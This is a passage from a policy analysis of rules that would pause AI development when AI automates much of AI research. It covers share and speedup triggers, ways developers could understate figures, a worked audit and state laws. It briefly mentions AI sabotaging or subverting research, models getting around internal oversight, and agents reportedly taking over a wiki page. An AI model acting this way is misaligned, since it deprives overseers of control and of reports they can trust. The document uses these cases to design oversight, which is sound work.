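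If a tenfold uplift came only from automating old tasks, Amdahl's law would require a task share of at least 90%. Redwood Research estimates that doubling the pace would take a 5.3-fold uplift, which would require a share of 81%. Anthropic's estimate is about 40-fold, which would require 97.5%. A drafter who wanted to replace "twice the pace" with a percentage would have to pick one of these conversions.

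That is one good reason to write the speedup into the rule directly. Another is that the companies worry about the pace itself. Anthropic says it is concerned that automated AI research could make every other dangerous capability arrive very quickly. Tests of what AI could do have a different advantage, because a company can run them on a model before its staff have used it much. Requiring AI to be able to do *all* the work also avoids disputes over how to weight the tasks, because a complete list adds up to 100% under any weighting. The drawback is that the warning comes only when almost no human work is left.

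### Adding a share to the rule

AI's share of AI research could still be useful at an earlier stage. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may make sense to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding duties. AI's share of the tasks on a fixed list fits that description, and the logs Anthropic plans to keep of all critical development would supply much of the data.

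Three possible rules differ in how they use the share:

- **Share rule:** the laboratory pauses when AI does 75% of the tasks on a frozen list.
- **Joint rule:** it pauses when AI does 75% of those tasks *and* overall progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without AI.
- **Staged rule:** it has to report its figures and let outsiders estimate its speedup once AI does 50% of the tasks. It pauses when progress is twice as fast, whatever the share.

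The example laboratory has a task share of 80% and an overall multiplier of 1.6. In a hypothetical adviser laboratory, also with 100 researchers, AI's only work is half of the choosing and judging, which is 10% of the old work. But AI picks experiments so well that each one improves algorithms four times as much as before. If half of progress comes from larger training runs, the overall multiplier is (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 1), or 2.5.

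| Rule | Example laboratory (80%, multiplier 1.6) | Adviser laboratory (10%, multiplier 2.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share | Pauses | Carries on |
| Joint | Carries on | Carries on |
| Staged | Reports and carries on | Should pause, but has no duty to measure its speedup |

The share rule gives the wrong result for both laboratories if the aim is to stop a doubling. The joint rule does not pause the example laboratory, but its share condition makes no difference there, because the share would already be 89% by the time progress doubled. In the adviser laboratory, the same condition prevents a justified pause. A share condition makes more sense if the rule otherwise measures only the raw pace of progress, because it could help exclude a company that had merely bought more chips, but it would still exclude the adviser laboratory.

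The staged rule works better, provided that developers with a low AI share are still measured. A regulator could require every frontier developer to estimate its speedup once a year, and more often once AI's share of its research exceeds 50%. A laboratory where AI mainly advises on research directions is unlikely at present, since choosing them is among the things AI does worst, but an annual estimate is an easy precaution.

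The notice that the reporting stage would give depends on how fast the remaining human work shrinks. At Anthropic, the share of work that needed more than high-level supervision fell by a quarter between March and August 2026, a rate that would halve it in about a year. At that rate, the example laboratory would take a little over two years to go from a task share of 50% to 89%. Automation could easily speed up, and a company wanting to delay the reporting stage could relabel some of its work.

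### False alarms and missed alarms

Whether to risk a false alarm depends on what a pause costs and what it prevents. Let F be the cost of a pause, M the harm from letting a dangerous acceleration continue, and b the fraction of that harm a pause would prevent. If p is the probability that the acceleration is real and dangerous, a pause is worthwhile when

p > F ÷ (b × M)

Suppose the possible harm is ten times as large as the losses from a pause. If pausing would prevent all of the harm, a 10% chance that it will occur is enough to justify a pause. If competitors carry on and the pause prevents only a quarter of the harm, the chance has to be above 40%. Anthropic gives essentially this reason for no longer promising to pause alone. It says the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, while the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

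Nobody knows the values of F, M or b, but the formula helps explain why different stages need different evidence. The history of chip design suggests that a task share of 50% should raise p only slightly, which may be enough to justify reporting. A measured doubling of progress is much stronger evidence and could justify a pause.

Triggering a pause too late also does more harm as the speedup grows, which is not true of triggering it too early. This is a reason to set the threshold closer to Anthropic's doubling than to OpenAI's fivefold speedup, unless a false alarm would end all support for the rule.

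A pause prevents more harm if other companies join it, and disrupts less work after a false alarm if it can end quickly. Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme with both features in *Coordinated pausing*. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers pause related work once they are notified. They resume after analysing the danger and putting adequate precautions in place. The scheme relies on tests of individual models, but a measured doubling of progress could also trigger it.

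## Checking the figures that developers report

A pause trigger would depend on figures that developers compile about themselves, and developers currently benefit from high figures. For example, OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in an essay about its business, to illustrate what more capable models let customers do. Chan and colleagues think some companies might voluntarily report good results because these help with marketing and recruitment.

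If a high share triggered a pause, developers would have an incentive to understate it. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, so a three-month halt to work on that scale would idle nearly $5 billion worth of staff and chips, and the developer could also fall behind competitors. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. To protect their reputations, researchers might also play down AI's part in important decisions.

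Companies had no reason to understate the figures they published before any rule existed. If a company reported 76% one year and 60% the next, even though its agents were doing more, it would have to explain the drop. A regulator could also require companies to keep calculating the figure by their old method alongside any new one, so that a change of definition could not be mistaken for a change in the research.

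### Lower figures for the same research

The example laboratory could report a lower figure for every one of its shares, even though the same mix of people and AI does the same research in each row of the table.

| Measure | Change | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task share, counting only full automation | A person approves each result with one click | 80% | 0% |
| Task share, equal weights | The laboratory splits choosing and judging into five tasks | 67% | 29% |
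| Hour share, running time | It counts 50 product engineers as researchers | 29% | 21% |
| Hour share, human-equivalent time | A contractor runs the experiments with the same agents | 80% | 71% |
| Spending share | It halves the internal price of AI labour | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Capital share | It buys its experiments from a sister company as a service | 78% | 11% |
| Contribution share, Shapley value | It lists chips as a separate contributor | 40% | 27% |

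A developer could also stay under the trigger by leaving some tools out of the count. OpenAI says its data cover "most, but not all" use of coding agents, because the tools change quickly. A trigger set at 75% of running time is reached at three agent-workdays per human workday, so leaving out another 4% of agent time would have put OpenAI back under it.

The progress multiplier is harder to lower by relabeling staff or tasks, but a developer could still lower it by measuring progress against what last year's AI would have allowed, instead of against progress with no AI. If the rule ignores progress that comes from extra chips, as Anthropic's threshold does, the developer could also attribute more of its progress to chips.

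Many of these choices have innocent explanations. OpenAI's broad definition of a researcher lowers AI's share, yet OpenAI published the result when a high share was good publicity. So an auditor can't infer bad faith just because a definition suits the company. A rule that fixes the definitions in advance makes the company's motives matter less.

### Chan and colleagues' fourteen metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics in four groups and rated how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive the information is. The last column shows which metrics they expect to indicate the extent of automation. The others concern how well people oversee AI's work and how much oversight that work needs.

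| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Extent of automation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental | AI's scores on research tasks | High | Low | Yes |
| Experimental | AI compared with people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Experimental | Whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | No |
| Experimental | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate | No |
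| Experimental | Fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low | Yes |
| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Yes |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Operational | Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | No |
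| Operational | AI's attempts to subvert real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | No |
| Organisational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Yes |
| Organisational | Distribution of computing use | Moderate to high | High | Yes |
| Organisational | Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate | Yes |
| Organisational | List of what AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Yes |

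The metrics most useful to an auditor are staff time, headcount, computing use, capital share and permission lists, because all five draw on how a company operates.

Software would measure staff time by classifying what is on researchers' screens. Chan and colleagues would separate ordinary research, such as designing experiments, from work with AI, such as giving agents instructions and reviewing their output. A large shift from the first to the second would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss hours that people spend thinking away from their desks, and choosing research questions probably involves a lot of such thinking.

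Headcount is easier to get, since personnel departments already record it. Chan and colleagues would break it down by team and exclude business staff and anyone who builds products on top of existing models. But a company might keep hiring while AI takes over more work, because people become more valuable at the tasks AI can't do. In the example laboratory, headcount stays at 100 researchers after automation.

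The breakdown of computing use would separate the computing used by the company's own agents from that used for training, experiments, tests and serving customers. The section on research spending covers the capital share.

A permission list sets out which actions AI may take, such as changing production code or launching a training run, and how much human approval each one needs. It would reveal whether a company that reports little automation lets agents launch large training runs alone. It would not reveal whether human approval is perfunctory, which Chan and colleagues note is possible, because it records only the official rules. Two of their other metrics could help detect perfunctory approval. If reviewers rarely catch an AI that has been told to sabotage an experiment, or if reviewed work has as many defects as unreviewed work, the reviews probably add little.

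They advise governments to set up confidential reporting for four of the metrics: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, computing use and capital share. The reports might be industry-wide totals, which would protect secrets and could reveal a trend. But totals could not trigger a pause at one company, because nobody could tell which company had crossed the threshold.

### What an auditor would need

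| Measure | Company records | Checks from outside | What rests on judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task share | Project plans, time records, agent logs | Tests of what the models can do | Weights, and how much of a shared task AI did |
| Hour share | Payroll, contractors' invoices, agent logs, cluster schedules | Staff numbers from public profiles | Who counts as a researcher, and whether waiting counts as work |
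| Share of code | Code history, with labels for AI's lines | Only the code that the company publishes | Who wrote a line that both AI and a person edited |
| Spending share | Payroll, agent logs, chip and electricity bills | Suppliers' invoices, list prices | The internal price of AI labour |
| Capital share | Research accounts, tax records, cluster schedules | Financial filings, suppliers' invoices | How to divide chips between research and customers |
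| Contribution share | Experiment records, design documents, code history | Repeats of some experiments | Almost all of it, including the rule for dividing credit |
| Progress multiplier | Dated scores for all models, staff surveys, computing use | Independent tests and surveys | How fast progress would have been without AI |

Code history can also help check human sign-off, because it records when an agent proposed a change and when a person accepted it. Someone who approved 300 changes in an hour spent an average of 12 seconds on each. Many changes are trivial, so speed alone doesn't prove that the approval was nominal, and the auditor would also have to look at some of the changes.

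The records are best for measures that are weak indicators of self-acceleration, such as running time. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to survey staff by a standard method. For the multiplier, this would at least stop each company from choosing its own questions.

### Auditing an hour-share claim

Suppose a rule requires the example laboratory to pause when AI supplies 25% of working time, measured by running time. The measure includes subagents and agents that a contractor runs for the laboratory, but excludes time an agent is idle after finishing a job. A working year is 2,000 hours for both people and agents.

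The laboratory reports 60,000 agent-hours (30 agent-years) and 120 researchers, which gives AI 20% of the total. An auditor could check the claim in six steps.

1. **Count the people.** Payroll confirms that the research division has 120 staff. Their job descriptions show that 20 of them build customer products, so the auditor removes them.
2. **Look for missing agents.** The 60,000 hours come from the logs of the laboratory's main coding tool. According to the cluster schedule, that tool accounts for only five-sixths of the computing power that staff use to run agents. The rest went to a newer tool that monitors experiments, whose logs contain another 12,000 hours.
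3. **Look for missing chips.** The auditor compares the cluster schedule with invoices for every chip the laboratory bought or rented. They match, so the laboratory is unlikely to be running agents on a cluster it has not disclosed.
4. **Follow payments to other companies.** One contractor ran experiments for the laboratory with 8,000 hours of agent time. The laboratory's own researchers supervised the work, so the human total does not change.
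5. **Test what the hours contain.** The auditor picks 400 random moments from the logs and finds that the agent had finished its job and was idle in 40 of them. That removes about 10% of the agent time.
6. **Recalculate and state the uncertainty.** AI's share is 26%. The idle time could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 13%, which gives a range of 25.8% to 27.1%, so the laboratory has crossed the threshold.

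| After each correction | Agent-years | Person-years | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The laboratory's report | 30 | 120 | 20% |
| Remove product staff | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| Add the newer tool | 36 | 100 | 26% |
| Add the contractor's agents | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Remove idle time | 36 | 100 | 26% |

The laboratory might object that its researchers work 50 hours a week, not the 40 that a 2,000-hour year implies. At 2,500 hours each, AI's share would be 22% and there would be no pause. Any working week longer than about 43 hours would put the share below 25%. Payroll records can't resolve the dispute, because salaried staff rarely record their hours. The rule therefore fixes the length of the working year, which makes the share somewhat less accurate but avoids the argument. OpenAI did much the same when it used a standard eight-hour workday.

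An auditor of OpenAI's real claim could start with a rough consistency check, dividing the average use estimated earlier (at least $940 per researcher per day) by Jungco's 24.8 agent-hours per human workday. The result is at least $38 per hour of agent time, if both figures cover the same people and tools. If the raw logs showed a much lower cost per hour, the agents might have spent much of their time waiting, or the two figures might cover different tools.

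The same audit would be much less conclusive for human-equivalent time. The auditor could verify which jobs the agents had finished, but would still have to estimate how long people would have taken to do them. METR tested such estimates and found that they were typically off by a factor of two or three.

### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover AI use inside the largest developers, but none of these laws requires a company to report how much of its research AI does.

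Under California's SB 53, a developer must explain its risk assessments and safeguards before it uses a frontier model extensively inside the company (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It must also address the risk that a model will get around internal oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). But an analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill set no specific standards for these disclosures. The final law does not require independent audits. An earlier draft would have required them starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

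The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties on internal use and does not require audits. But it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could perhaps use this power to require figures on AI's share of research without another law.

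Illinois goes furthest. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.

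The Illinois audit checks whether a company has met the law's requirements for its safety framework, including whether it follows that framework. If a company promised in its framework to measure AI's share of research hours every quarter, the auditor would have to check whether it did. Without such a promise, the auditor would have little reason to examine agent logs and payroll.

The ban on false statements in New York and Illinois has a similar gap. A false figure for AI's share of research would be illegal only if it misled people about catastrophic risk, how the company manages that risk, or whether it complies with its own framework. Both laws define catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Both laws exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would probably protect a company that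 openly used a generous definition.

The fines are also small compared with the cost of a pause. Both states can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI's research budget in 2025 came to more than $2 million an hour. To deter a company that cares only about money,

penalty > gain from misreporting ÷ chance of getting caught

If avoiding a pause is worth $1 billion and an audit has a 50% chance of exposing a false report, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion to deter false reporting. Damage to a company's reputation and liability to investors would add to the fine, but a pause rule would still need much larger penalties than these laws provide.

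Employees could reveal things that are missing from records, such as an unlisted tool or an instruction to relabel work. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates. But its whistleblower protections apply to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant who noticed a false payroll figure might not qualify.

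### OpenAI's case for mandatory tracking

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its June policy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), describes how this could work. Companies would share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check the measurements using methods CAISI had developed. Companies would also publish reports on how they track their progress, but could redact trade secrets.

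This would come closer to auditing AI's share of research than any of the state laws. It would not create a pause trigger, because OpenAI names no threshold and would not let CAISI block a model's release. OpenAI also wants the federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that before CAISI had working methods and enough assessors, Illinois's audits could end before anything replaced them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related criticism, that OpenAI lists obligations without saying what must be in place before each one can be met.

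Two California bills may help supply some of the missing auditors. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. Both had passed the legislature by September 9. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, announced the company's support for both bills and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

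OpenAI says it will keep publishing its progress even if no law requires it, while protecting security and proprietary information. Because disclosure is voluntary, the company decides what falls under that exception. The same week, Fortune reported evidence that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki page. That was a safety incident rather than a research figure, but it shows why a regulator might not want to rely on a company to choose what it publishes.

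### Secrecy, privacy and access

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of these records. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of computing use as highly sensitive because it shows competitors how many chips a company has and how productively it uses them. Pay records could embarrass staff, and software that monitors researchers' screens raises privacy concerns.

An hour-share audit could avoid most of these problems. The auditor needs to know how many people work in research and when each agent started and stopped, but not who gave the instructions or what they were. Only the check for idle time requires looking at what agents were doing, and it covers just 400 moments in a year's work. Measuring spending share requires each team's total pay, not individual salaries. Measuring task share is more intrusive because someone has to read project records to decide who did what,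 although the company could replace names with codes.

Illinois offers a workable model for protecting trade secrets. A developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. It must publish the audit report with appropriate redactions within 30 days, and keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. These restrictions protect the company but make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's work. A company could also use them to slow an audit, so a pause rule would need a deadline for giving auditors access.

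A regulator could keep the details confidential and publish only whether a company was above or below the threshold, which a pause would reveal anyway. But outsiders then couldn't tell how much the result depended on definitions. In the worked audit, the laboratory's share was 20% by its own count, 26% under the rule and 22% with a longer working week. If the regulator also published the definitions and the size of each correction, outsiders could judge the result without seeing any logs or payslips.
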